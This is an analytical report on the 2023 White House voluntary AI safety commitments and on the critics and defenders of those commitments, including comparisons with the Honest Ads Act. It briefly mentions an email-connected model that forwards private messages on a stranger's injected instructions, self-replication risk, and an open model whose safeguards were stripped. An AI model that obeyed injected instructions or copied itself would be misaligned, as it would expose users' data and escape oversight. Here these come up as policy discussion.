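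The senators' position was close to that of the White House, which had described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules. They differed mainly in tone and in their worry about what would happen if those rules never came. Axios noted that the senators' scepticism would not mean much if Congress did nothing.

Republican senators seem to have said less about the commitments themselves. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, asked at the July hearing whether AI would turn out more like the internet or the atom bomb, according to Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023). He did not favour self-regulation, and had joined Blumenthal in a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media companies from liability for what users post. John Thune of South Dakota, another Republican,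 was planning a bill on AI certification for the autumn, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers, White House and Industry Continue the Push for AI Regulation* (2023). Members of both parties therefore wanted binding rules, though the parties had not agreed on what the rules should be.

### Social media and the Honest Ads Act

Steyer, Blumenthal and Gill pointed to recent history, and Steyer and Blumenthal named social media. Axios described the pattern they had in mind, in which lawmakers propose a bill, technology companies quickly offer a new promise, and the bill dies. One of its examples was the regulation of online political advertising, where Klobuchar had first-hand experience.

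In October 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russian buyers had paid for political advertisements during the 2016 election, Klobuchar, Warner and the Republican John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. Broadcasters already had to disclose who paid for political advertisements, and the bill would have extended similar duties to the internet. Its main requirement, according to *The Honest Ads Act* from Warner's office, was that platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors keep a public file on every buyer who spent more than $500 in total on political advertisements. The file would have included a copy of each advertisement, its audience, the number of views, the dates, the price and the buyer's contact details.

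Days after the senators introduced the bill, Facebook announced its own plan to verify political advertisers. Its lobbyists then told Congress that the company was "voluntarily complying" with most of the bill and asked why a law was needed, according to an unnamed congressional aide quoted in the Quartz article *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's battle to kill the Honest Ads Act*. Public filings showed that Facebook had spent nearly $3.1 million on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2017, on this bill among other subjects, and had hired a firm founded by Warner's former chief of staff. In public, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported most of the bill and said Facebook would implement most of it whether or not it passed.

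Facebook and Twitter endorsed the bill in April 2018 and announced new disclosure requirements for political advertisements a month later. Klobuchar welcomed these but said Congress should still pass the bill so that all major platforms would follow the same rules (Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar Statement on New Facebook and Twitter Disclosure Requirements*). The table compares the bill with what the platforms did.

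| The bill's requirement | What platforms did voluntarily | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public file of political advertisements | Facebook and Twitter opened public libraries in 2018 | X, formerly Twitter, was late with updates just before the 2024 election |
| A notice naming the buyer | Facebook added a "Paid for by" label | Buyers could enter a false name |
| Reasonable efforts to keep out foreign buyers | Facebook checked the buyer's identity and US address | The check did not cover the name on the label |
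| The same duties for all large platforms | Each platform chose its own rules | Twitter banned political advertisements in 2019 and later allowed them again |
| Penalties for breach | None | A platform paid no fine when its checks failed |

Vice News exposed the false names in October 2018. After one of its staff proved US residence with a postcard, Facebook approved ads labelled as paid for by each of the 100 sitting senators, including Klobuchar. The Verge's *Without new laws, Facebook has no reason to fix its broken ad system* (2018) reported the test and observed that momentum on the bill had stalled once Facebook adopted its own rules. X's late updates to its political ad disclosures were a smaller failure, but they came in the last days of a presidential campaign in which X's owner, Elon Musk, was spending heavily on one side (Deccan Herald, *Elon Musk's X falls behind on updating political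 ad disclosures*).

The bill never became law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2019, with the Republican Lindsey Graham replacing McCain, who had died. Democrats also put it into the For the People Act, a broad elections bill that passed the House and stalled in the Senate. The sponsors introduced it again in February 2023, five months before the AI commitments. Warner argued then that the platforms' recent reversals on other policies showed that "we should not rely on voluntary action" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Klobuchar, Graham Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Transparency and Accountability* (2023)). The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, and ProPublica's *Honest Ads Act* (2023) lists no action after the referral. BillTrack50's *Honest Ads Act* (2023) records that the House version died in committee when that Congress ended in January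 2025.

The Federal Election Commission did give voters part of what the bill promised. In December 2022 it approved a rule on disclaimers for paid political messages on the internet, which took effect the following March (FEC, *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022)). The rule covers the notice that names the buyer but not the public file.

### How far the comparison holds

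The history of social media gives critics their best evidence that voluntary measures do not last. Free Press (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter content moderation, counted 17 policies against hate, harassment and false information that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. One was a Meta policy on transparency and labels in political advertising. The count depends on which policies the group considered critical. Most of the policies were also the companies' own rules, so dropping them broke no promise to a government.

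The European Union's voluntary code of practice on disinformation is a closer parallel, because companies signed it at the request of public authorities. Musk withdrew Twitter from the code in May 2023, while Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Meta's platforms remained, according to MediaPost's *X Cuts Election Integrity Staff, After Promising Expansion*. The company also promised a larger election team in August and then cut its existing election staff. The code therefore kept most of its signatories but lost the one whose new owner disliked it. This is a narrower criticism than Steyer's, but still a serious one, because any signatory could abandon the White House commitments without notice.

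The Vice test supports the critics' concern about the quality of compliance. Facebook checked buyers and displayed labels as it had promised, but the labels were worthless when buyers were willing to lie. A signatory of the AI commitments could likewise run a red-teaming programme or use a watermark that did not work. With nobody assigned to test these measures, the public would depend on a journalist or academic with enough access to discover the failure.

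The claim that voluntary promises stop legislation is harder to prove. The order of events fits, and Facebook's lobbyists apparently made that argument. But the Honest Ads Act had other problems. Mitch McConnell, who controlled the Senate's agenda as majority leader, doubted that it was necessary. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in *Well-Intentioned Honest Ads Bill Raises Serious Free Speech Concerns* that the $500 threshold would deter ordinary people who did not want their names and messages on the public record. The bill was still stuck in 2023, after Vice had embarrassed Facebook and while a sponsor chaired the committee. Voluntary disclosure probably weakened the case for the bill, but the bill seems unlikely to have passed otherwise.

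The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that Facebook had changed its advertising rules to forestall regulation, but saw "good reason to believe" that self-regulation could address lawmakers' concerns better than the government could. The advertising libraries give that argument some support, since voters got them years before any law would have required them, but the false labels count against it.

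The two cases also differ. In 2017 the platforms were responding to a finished bill, and their promises gave senators a reason not to vote on it. In July 2023 the Senate had no comparable AI bill close to a vote, and the administration that negotiated the promises was publicly asking for legislation. Several AI companies also favoured licensing, at least in public. A voluntary phase can end in law, as it did in Europe. Binding EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, after what *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (Sifaoui, 2025) calls a long series of failures in voluntary governance. The analogy is therefore a good guide to how unenforced promises tend to decay, but a weaker guide to whether they prevent a law.

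### Morar and Trivedi's proposals

David Morar and Prem Trivedi, who worked on policy at New America's Open Technology Institute, accepted that the commitments were voluntary. Five days after the announcement, they argued that a promise can be enforceable without the government if companies and civil society build the means to enforce it. They proposed target dates, interim reports, independent audits, and consequences that companies and civil society would set together.

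Target dates would have fixed the watermarking promise in particular, which had no deadline. The two authors wanted targets for the trial and public versions of watermarks and for the public reports, arguing that companies racing to release products would otherwise have little reason to put transparency first. A missed target would not prove bad faith, because the technology might be harder than expected, but the company would have to explain the delay.

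Interim reports would have covered the companies' progress on the commitments, unlike the promised reports on models. A short statement every six months, under the same eight headings, would have let outsiders compare the signatories without searching through blog posts and policy pages. But the companies would have written the reports themselves, so one that had done little on insider threats could have described its programme in general terms, and readers would have had no way to tell.

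That is why the proposal for audits was the most valuable of the four. Auditors with access to a company's records could check promises about things outsiders cannot see, such as who can reach the model weights and how much time testers had. Security auditing is an established trade, so security audits could have started fairly soon. Red-teaming would have been harder to audit without an agreed method, but an auditor could still have confirmed how many outsiders tested a model and which version they saw. In the earlier example, audits would raise the chance of discovery from one in ten to something much higher.

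The proposal on consequences is the least developed. Companies and civil society would "collectively define and enforce" them, but Morar and Trivedi did not suggest what they might be. Advocacy groups cannot fine anyone. The most they could realistically do is publish a finding that a company had broken its promise, or ask the other signatories to remove it from the list. Either step would only add to the bad publicity. A company with enough at stake could accept that damage, or refuse to join the arrangement in the first place.

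Morar and Trivedi also wanted advocates and academics to help write the standards that would make the promises specific. They pointed out that the commitments left consultation with civil society to the companies' discretion and did not mention it in the section on trust. They expected proper consultation to take longer but to produce standards that lawmakers could later use. They appealed partly to the companies' self-interest, arguing that weak self-regulation would anger Congress and might lead to badly designed laws.

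They were clear that none of this would replace legislation. The seven rivals also probably would not have accepted audits in July 2023, given how loosely they had worded the promises they did accept. But the proposals would have cost less than a new federal agency, and the White House could have asked for the first two in the September round without changing the law.

### The September round

After seven weeks of criticism over enforcement, the White House still did not ask for dates, progress reports, audits or penalties. The revised text that eight more companies accepted on 12 September had none of these.

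The press reported this matter-of-factly. *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, a report on The Verge, said the agreements were voluntary, "so there is no punishment if the companies fail to follow through". Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe* also said that the measures were not regulations and that the government did not enforce them. It quoted the promise of Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, to use "every lever" available. NPR (2023) repeated the administration's description of the pledges as a "bridge" to government action and noted that senators would meet AI executives behind closed doors the next day.

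That meeting drew much more criticism than the new signatures did. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had invited executives including Musk, Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google to a private forum, and more than 60 senators attended, according to The Washington Times (2023). Hawley refused to go to what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and asked why Congress would invite monopolists to give it advice and then shut out the public (Fortune (2023)). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, did not see why the organisers had kept the press out. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine" (Washington Examiner, *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation after forum*). Schumer replied that he wanted an unvarnished conversation and would open some later forums to the public.

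These senators objected to the forum, not the commitments, but the two complaints overlap because in both cases companies helped shape the rules for their own products while outsiders had little chance to watch. Merve Hickok, who led the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the connection in the Deccan Herald report on the September signatures. She said the companies had outsized resources and influenced policymakers in several ways, and that their voices "can't be privileged over civil society".

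Blumenthal and Hawley had meanwhile proposed a framework, published that month by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, with both the monitor and the penalty that the commitments lacked. Companies would need licences from an independent oversight body with the power to audit them. State attorneys general might share in enforcement, and people could sue over privacy breaches, violations of civil rights and other harms.

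At the forum, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna opposed licensing, a day after his company signed the commitments. An attendee who spoke to reporters anonymously said there was nevertheless broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems (Fortune). The companies had already promised to use outside experts in red-teaming, but each company could choose its own experts. The executives and senators would still have had to settle who would appoint the assessors and whether anyone outside the company would see their findings.

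## The criticism of what the commitments left out

Other critics were more troubled by what the companies had never promised, which audits and penalties could not have enforced. They pointed to gaps concerning the chatbots and image generators already in use, harms such as discrimination and workplace surveillance, and the books and pictures used to build the models. Some also objected that the White House had worked out the terms with the companies, and thought this explained many of the gaps.

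### Senator Warner and the models already in use

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised these gaps several times over four weeks. On 21 July he called the commitments "a step in the right direction" and said the country also needed "some degree of regulation" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action*, 2023). He said that businesses were already building AI into consumer finance and critical infrastructure, and that vendors who talked about safety had repeatedly rushed out products that were unreliable and easy to exploit.

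Three days later, Warner (2023) complained in a letter to Biden that the commitments largely applied to the companies' most advanced products, and that the companies did not seem inclined to extend them to weaker models or to models they had released openly. He argued that less capable models could produce "the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise", partly because more people used them.

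The argument depends on the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new frontier model has one million users and an older free model has 100 million. Even if each user of the older model is fifty times less likely to misuse it, the older model will account for twice as many incidents. Those incidents may be less serious, since one successful attack with a new model could do more damage than thousands of phishing emails. But Warner wanted the commitments to cover both kinds of model, so he did not need to show that the older ones were more dangerous.

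Warner gave no figures on misuse in the letter, but he soon had an example of harmful output from products already on sale. On 10 August he wrote to OpenAI, Google and Snap about a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which had found that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI consistently generated content promoting eating disorders (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Presses AI Companies to Stop Promoting Eating Disorders* (2023)). The researchers prompted the chatbots themselves, so the study is better evidence of how easily users could get such material than of how often they did. It still illustrates the gap in the commitments, because the July promises about particular models did not apply to any of these products, and Snap had not signed.

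Warner was also worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can change the model or block an abusive customer. Once people have copied the weights, it can do neither, so it has to find the flaw before release. This is a good reason for Warner's view that open models would benefit from the same pre-release promises. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security went a little further, telling the center that there should "probably" be guardrails on a developer's ability to distribute a model widely if people could use it to threaten national security.

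Ee and O'Brien counted the lack of detail about open release among the most notable omissions, but found it unsurprising because most of the other signatories were more reluctant than Meta to publish their models. Supporters of open release argue that it makes companies more accountable and lets many outsiders look for faults, while opponents worry about misuse. There are commercial interests on both sides.

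### The promises Warner wanted added

In his letter to Biden, Warner proposed that the administration extend all the commitments to less capable models, add promises aimed at consumers, and work more closely with the industry on national security.

The consumer promises would have committed companies to prevent particular abuses through their development practices, their licence terms and monitoring after release. Warner listed four abuses:

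- making intimate images of people without their consent;
- social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour;
- real-time facial recognition where no legal protections or due process safeguards applied;
- spreading the means for malicious hacking, or for producing biological or chemical agents.

The last item overlaps with the dangers that testers must already consider under the red-teaming commitment. But under that commitment companies look for dangers, whereas Warner wanted them to stop people exploiting them. The other three items have no counterpart in either text. Facial recognition would have fitted poorly, because the scope clause covers only generative models and facial recognition systems do not generate anything. Monitoring after release would not have worked for open models, since a company cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

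Warner based the third proposal on conversations with leading vendors, who had confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity, such as a suspected intrusion into their networks, foreign actors using their tools to write malware, or efforts to mislead voters. Warner thought the right agencies existed, including the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but that the government had not fully activated them. In June his committee had approved a provision directing the president to draw up a strategy for this. If Warner's account is right, some companies had promised to work towards sharing information with governments without knowing which office to contact, a practical defect that critics of the commitment's wording had missed.

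### The letters to 13 companies

On 16 August Warner sent the seven signatories almost identical letters. In announcing the letters, his office called the commitments "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023)). Warner (2023) thanked each company, asked it to extend all the July commitments to its less capable models, and repeated his list of abuses, this time explicitly mentioning child sexual abuse material. He also said that the July commitments matched much of what he had requested from AI companies in April. The companies had not, however, promised the better documentation of training data that he had also requested.

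The other six letters went to Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI, none of which had signed. Warner told each that he had hoped to see it among the participants, and asked five questions:

1. Was it talking to the administration about joining?
2. Was it already doing some or all of what the commitments described?
3. If not, was it willing to promise to do so?
4. Would it make additional promises, above all against the abuses on his list?
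5. Were there other promises that it thought a future version should include?

Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, less than four weeks later, and Apple signed the following July. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral did not join. The letters may have helped, but the White House may well have been talking to some of these companies already, as Warner's first question implies. Midjourney's absence mattered most for Warner's purposes, because the company made a popular image generator and intimate images were at the top of his list.

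The September text met a small part of his main request. Its scope clause covered some models well behind the frontier, but only for the eight new signatories. The clause still excluded products already on sale, and the drafters added none of the consumer promises.

### Bender's objection to speculative risks

The linguist Emily Bender thought the drafters had worried about the wrong things. The commitments promised "significant attention" to tool use and to models copying themselves, and she told Tech Brew that this did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected the promise came from a belief that language models are a step towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, and that humanity needs protection from such a system. She called this a "weird fantasy world".

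This objection is strongest as a point about priorities. Safety teams have limited time, and a team that spends a month testing whether a model could copy itself to another server has a month less to test whether it treats job applicants fairly. If companies believe in the distant danger, or think it makes their products look impressive, they may choose the first task without having to justify the choice.

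Bender's evidence for the motive was weak. She guessed that Nvidia and IBM might have been absent in July because they tended not to talk about general intelligence. Both companies signed in September, when self-replication was still on the list. However, the relevance qualifier in the revised text let IBM sign without conceding that any of its products might self-replicate.

She was more convincing about self-replication than about tool use. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), a later version of the Associated Press report of 21 July, also described self-replication and control of physical systems as "more theoretical dangers". But tool use includes ordinary arrangements, such as connecting a model to someone's email, where it can forward a private message because a stranger emailed instructions to do so. People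 can want companies to test for that without believing in sentient machines.

### Bias, privacy and children in the two texts

Critics wanted companies or the law to address several present harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology spoke of harms to individuals, "including bias and discrimination", in remarks collected by Common Dreams. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the list of commitments contained problems "comfortable to business as usual" and left out others, such as competition and discrimination. She added that the companies had promised research on privacy and bias, but "robust bodies of research" on both already existed, and "what we need is accountability" (AI Now Institute's *Top Tech Firms Commit to AI Safeguards*).

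In both texts, the promises on red-teaming, public reports and research all cover bias, giving it much the same standing as weapons risks. Kak was therefore not quite right that discrimination was missing.

The commitments give weaker protection to privacy and children. Testers do not have to consider either subject and the reports do not have to cover them, so the only remaining provisions are privacy research and the general pledge. The September text also dropped the July preamble's duty to protect children from harm. A company could have kept all eight commitments without checking whether its chatbot gave a teenager advice on starving herself.

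Kak's remark about accountability is more convincing, because developers are often not the people who discriminate. If a landlord uses a chatbot to rank tenants' applications and it penalises people with foreign names, the developer may still have kept its promises in full by testing the model for bias and publishing the results. That does not help a rejected applicant unless a law lets her challenge the landlord or the developer. More research would not help her either, since the problem is already well known.

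### The case for starting with frontier models

The White House had reasons for concentrating on the most capable systems, a focus that Ee and O'Brien found notable. They also observed that documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework often cover national security concerns alongside privacy and fairness, while the commitments gave those concerns prominence. The administration had already published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and privacy in automated systems. On this view, the commitments filled a gap in existing policy, and critics were unfair to judge them as the whole of that policy.

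Ee and O'Brien also connected the commitments to worries that had little to do with machines taking over:

- Senior cybersecurity officials were concerned that malicious people could use future models to plan attacks or interfere with elections.
- Two senators had proposed a bipartisan bill to examine whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.
- Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, as had Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace.

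This weakens Bender's suggestion that one belief about general intelligence shaped the whole document. Officials had separate reasons to care about weapons, hacking and theft, although those reasons do not explain the concern about self-replication.

Defenders can go further than Ee and O'Brien did and argue that the most capable models pose the least understood risks. After a model has been on sale for a year, its users have found many of its faults and its maker knows roughly how people abuse it. Nobody has that experience with a model stronger than any before it, so testing before release is the best chance to find a danger before it does harm. The drafters' admission that the science of evaluating models was unsettled gives this argument some support.

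The argument supports covering frontier models but does not justify excluding all others. Companies already knew about many of the faults in older models, but none of the eight promises required them to fix anything. Extending some of the promises to other models would also have been cheap. A bug bounty costs little more if it includes last year's model, and Microsoft had separately promised to test its AI systems without any frontier threshold. Full red-teaming of every old and minor model would have been expensive, so a compromise might have applied bounties and public reports to everything on sale and kept intensive testing for the strongest new models.

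The phrase "overall more powerful" also excluded narrow systems, although the least understood risks are not always in the most capable models. For example, a small program that clones voices from a few seconds of recording may be excellent for fraud but useless for anything else. It would never be more powerful overall than GPT-4, so the July text would not cover it, however novel its dangers were.

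### Training data, jobs and competition

The Associated Press noted that the pledge did not address the technology's effect on jobs or competition, the environmental resources needed to build models, or copyright in the works used to train them. The AP had an interest in the copyright question, since it had announced a deal the week before to license its news archive to OpenAI.

Neither the July nor the September version of the commitments covers training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Companies had gathered much of it from the internet without asking the people who made it. Nine days before the July announcement, the illustrator Karla Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems "depend entirely on vast quantities of copyrighted work", which companies used "without consent, credit, or compensation", and she asked Congress to amend the Copyright Act.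 Representatives of Adobe and Stability AI spoke at the same hearing, and both companies later accepted the September version.

Artists reacted to the commitments with frustration. In Hyperallergic's *Artists Skeptical of US Agreements with AI Companies*, Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association said the White House had "entirely" left out the creators whose work "props up this entire new industry". Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist who led the development of Glaze, a tool that helps artists stop AI from copying their style, said in the same article that the administration seemed "oblivious to the real risks at stake". He also doubted the promise most relevant to artists, watermarking, saying that no robust method existed for AI-made text or images.

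Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the comedian Sarah Silverman in her copyright suit against OpenAI and Meta, pointed out that three of the seven signatories already faced lawsuits over training data (Artnet News' *Artists Say Biden AI Deal Does Nothing to Protect Them*). Thousands of writers signed an open letter from the Authors Guild, which said that most of the books in training datasets came from pirate sites. The Guild also asked Congress to make companies seek permission, pay writers and disclose their data (Authors Guild's *Industry & Advocacy News*).

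The copyright lawsuits probably explain much of why the commitments left out training data. A company that listed the books it had trained on would have given evidence to the people suing it, and its lawyers would have advised against promising to do so. The administration could also reasonably have left it to the courts to decide whether the training was lawful. But neither reason explains why companies did not promise even a general description of their training data. They could have promised to disclose the broad types of source they used, and whether creators could opt out, without admitting that they had infringed copyright.

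Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, responded to the July announcement by warning that unregulated AI and automated monitoring had a "proven capacity" to undermine people's rights and their access to good jobs. The texts mention workers only in a promise to support education and training, which may help a clerk who needs a new occupation but does not help a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to time her breaks.

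The table compares what the companies promised on each subject with what critics wanted.

| Subject | In the July and September texts | What critics wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Testing, public reports and research | Accountability for known harms (AI Now Institute) |
| Privacy | Research, and a general promise | Accountability for known harms (AI Now Institute) |
| Children | A general promise | Measures against child sexual abuse images (Warner) |
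| Intimate images without consent | Nothing specific | Licence terms and monitoring (Warner) |
| Training data | Nothing | Consent, credit and payment (Ortiz) |
| Work | Support for education and training | Robust guardrails in the workplace (AFL-CIO) |
| Competition | Nothing | A wider public debate (AI Now Institute) |
| Environmental cost of AI | Nothing, though companies support AI research on climate change | The Associated Press noted the gap but proposed nothing |

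### Who took part in the talks

Kak thought the gaps resulted from how the White House had reached the agreement. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she told the AP. She said a broader public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because the results might affect their business models more directly. Training data and competition both fit her description well. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, Kak warned in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023) of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", who had the data, computing power and money. Leading companies are unlikely to volunteer commitments that would reduce that advantage.

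Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, also criticised the process, telling Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Bender said the government should regulate in the public interest without "compromising with companies" at all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, took almost the opposite view from Kak. He saw "good stuff" in the process and thought the content was "a bit of a mixed bag", according to Common Dreams.

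The companies had a say in the wording of the commitments, but the administration had also listened to people outside the industry about AI. According to a White House (2023) readout published on 3 July, officials discussed AI with representatives of the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders later that month. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO said afterwards that AI was already increasing surveillance, deskilling workers or eliminating jobs for many women and workers of colour (Kentucky AFL-CIO's *Today's AFL-CIO Press Clips* (2023)). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the Harris meeting among the administration's other work on AI, but does not mention any public consultation on the text.

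Wider talks could have changed the result only to a limited extent, as Kak's own argument shows. Voluntary promises need the agreement of those who make them, so if the companies would have refused the terms she wanted, including more people in the talks would have led to fewer signatories or no agreement. Her objection is in effect a case for legislation. Outsiders could still have improved the promises the companies did accept, for example by specifying what the public reports should contain about privacy or children.

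Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted that the July fact sheet left the European Union off its list of twenty governments the administration had consulted. The list did include France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, four of the EU's largest economies. But the EU's institutions were then negotiating the final version of the AI Act, a binding law that would apply to several of the companies that had made the commitments. Zanfir-Fortuna also pointed out that the fact sheet mentioned international efforts led by Japan, Britain and India but omitted the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation that was drafting an international agreement on AI. In September the White House published the same list of twenty countries and again did not mention the Council of Europe.

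## The defence of the commitments as a quick first step

On the day of the July announcement, White House officials accepted the critics' points that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised and that no mechanism existed to make them keep their word, according to a CNN report, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023). The officials defended the commitments as something that could start at once while a law was on its way. Others defended them because they preferred voluntary rules to statutes, or because they doubted that Congress would pass a law.

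### The administration's "bridge to regulation"

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, gave the fullest version of the argument. "It's a first step, it's a bridge to where we need to go," he told CNN. He said the White House had moved quickly because AI was developing faster than any technology before it. He expected outside red-teaming to "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation", and Diamond added that a regulator or licensing body might eventually take over the testing. Reed also thought the commitments would help industry and government "develop the capacities" to make AI safe.

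The point about capacity was sound, because the government had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called this "a bad place to be in" (Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023)). A regulator created that summer would have had no settled tests to apply. But the companies stood to learn more from the commitments than the government did. The commitments give officials no part in the testing, and the companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information with governments. The White House arranged some practice separately by encouraging companies including Google and OpenAI to open their systems to testers at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August.

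Like the critics, Reed and his superior, chief of staff Jeff Zients, drew on the history of social media. Reed said the industry had "made a mistake in warding off any kind of oversight" a decade earlier, so this bridge had to be "a sturdy one". Zients said the lesson was to move fast, because "we cannot chase this technology" (Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*). James Steyer of Common Sense Media had concluded from the same history that technology companies break voluntary pledges. These lessons are compatible, since a government can be right to act early and still choose a measure that is too weak.

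Zients, who had the most to say about enforcement, promised in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* to use "every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments", and added that "we do need legislation". NPR noted that the White House had not outlined exactly how it would hold the companies to account. In the Axios interview, he said the levers were for the government "to regulate and take action", a broader and vaguer aim than enforcing eight promises. He named no particular lever in either interview. He also told Axios that the government needed legislation to hire experts, to gain "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable", and to make its actions last. If the government still lacked that authority, the levers it already had were probably not strong.

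The administration also could not say when the companies would report on their progress or when anyone outside would check it, and it gave no timeline for the executive order it was drafting. Prabhakar promised "waves of action", and an official told reporters that the commitments did not remove the need for legislation. Axios pointed out that several draft bills went much further than the commitments, and warned that opponents of those bills could use the commitments as a reason to go slowly. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would be a "building block" for regulation or a "blocker" to it.

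Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the talks a closed-door deliberation with companies. CNN reported that the White House negotiated with the companies for more than two months but also sought the views of AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry, which softens this criticism. CNN did not name the experts, so it is hard to tell how much influence they had.

### Defenders who wanted a law to follow

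Three days after the announcement, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) annotated the fact sheet almost line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, called the commitments "a valuable first step" that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Michael Depp complained that the administration's many AI initiatives had mostly been non-binding, and said that going further would require Congress to act.

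Tim Fist, who had asked for ways companies could prove their compliance, also explained why a voluntary deal made sense for frontier systems. The seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build the most capable systems, so the White House could reach nearly all of them in one negotiation. Regulating narrow systems would matter too, he wrote, but so many companies could build them that getting voluntary promises from all the relevant ones would be "near impossible".

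This argument justifies the commitments' narrow scope better than any reason the White House gave. But it does not resolve Senator Warner's complaint, because the older chatbots he had in mind came largely from the same seven companies. The argument also weakens as more companies build frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, went on to build leading models and never signed the commitments.

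Another CNAS researcher, Caleb Withers, welcomed outside testing because there was no straightforward way to find all the dangerous things a model could do. One of his examples was an AI tool for discovering medicines, which researchers had reversed to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. However, the scope clause excluded narrow tools of this kind.

Scharre was as harsh as any critic on open models, calling the fact sheet's line about releasing weights "only when intended" a "gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and a version of one variant without its safeguards had appeared online within a day. Depp raised a related problem with the promise to encourage reports of flaws. A company cannot repair the copies of an open model that users hold, so a badly handled report may show attackers where the weakness is.

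Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, liked the process better than the content of the commitments. He thought voluntary efforts had a place alongside legislation and executive orders, partly because they help organisations understand "how they need to organize structurally" to govern AI (VentureBeat). This benefit is modest but plausible. To publish a safety report, for instance, a company has to decide who writes it, who approves it and who can demand test results from the engineers. Settling those questions would make it easier to comply with a later law. Venkatasubramanian seemed more interested in a possible executive order, which he called "the most concrete unilateral power" the White House had.

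Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights liked the promise to test models before release instead of waiting for problems to appear in public use. He also said it was vital that Congress promptly pass laws on transparency, privacy and research into risks. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies existential risk, called the agreement a "modest, but necessary, step" and hoped for many more (Common Dreams).

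These defenders agreed with the critics that nobody could enforce the promises, that the promises left important things out and that the country needed a law. Barrett's statement closely resembles that of Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the announcement "a welcome step" and then asked for enforceable measures. The defenders differed from the sharper critics mainly over what would happen next. Steyer and Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation expected companies to carry on as before, while Reed and Scharre hoped that early promises would make later rules easier to write. Venkatasubramanian and Reed explained how the commitments might prepare companies for a law, but not why the commitments would make Congress more likely to pass one.

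### The case for soft law over statutes

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, did not want the commitments to lead to a broad statute. They argued that soft law suited a technology developing as quickly as AI because it "can be created and refined much faster" than new laws and regulations, and that policymakers could oversee frontier models without hindering innovation if they worked closely with industry experts. They wanted the administration to keep adjusting the commitments as the risks changed, with advice from a wide variety of stakeholders, and to persuade its allies, above all the European Union, to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the proposed AI Act.

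The defenders were right about speed. The White House first met with the chief executives in May, had a signed text in July, and had a revised version with eight more signatories by September. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU institutions were still negotiating it in the summer of 2023.

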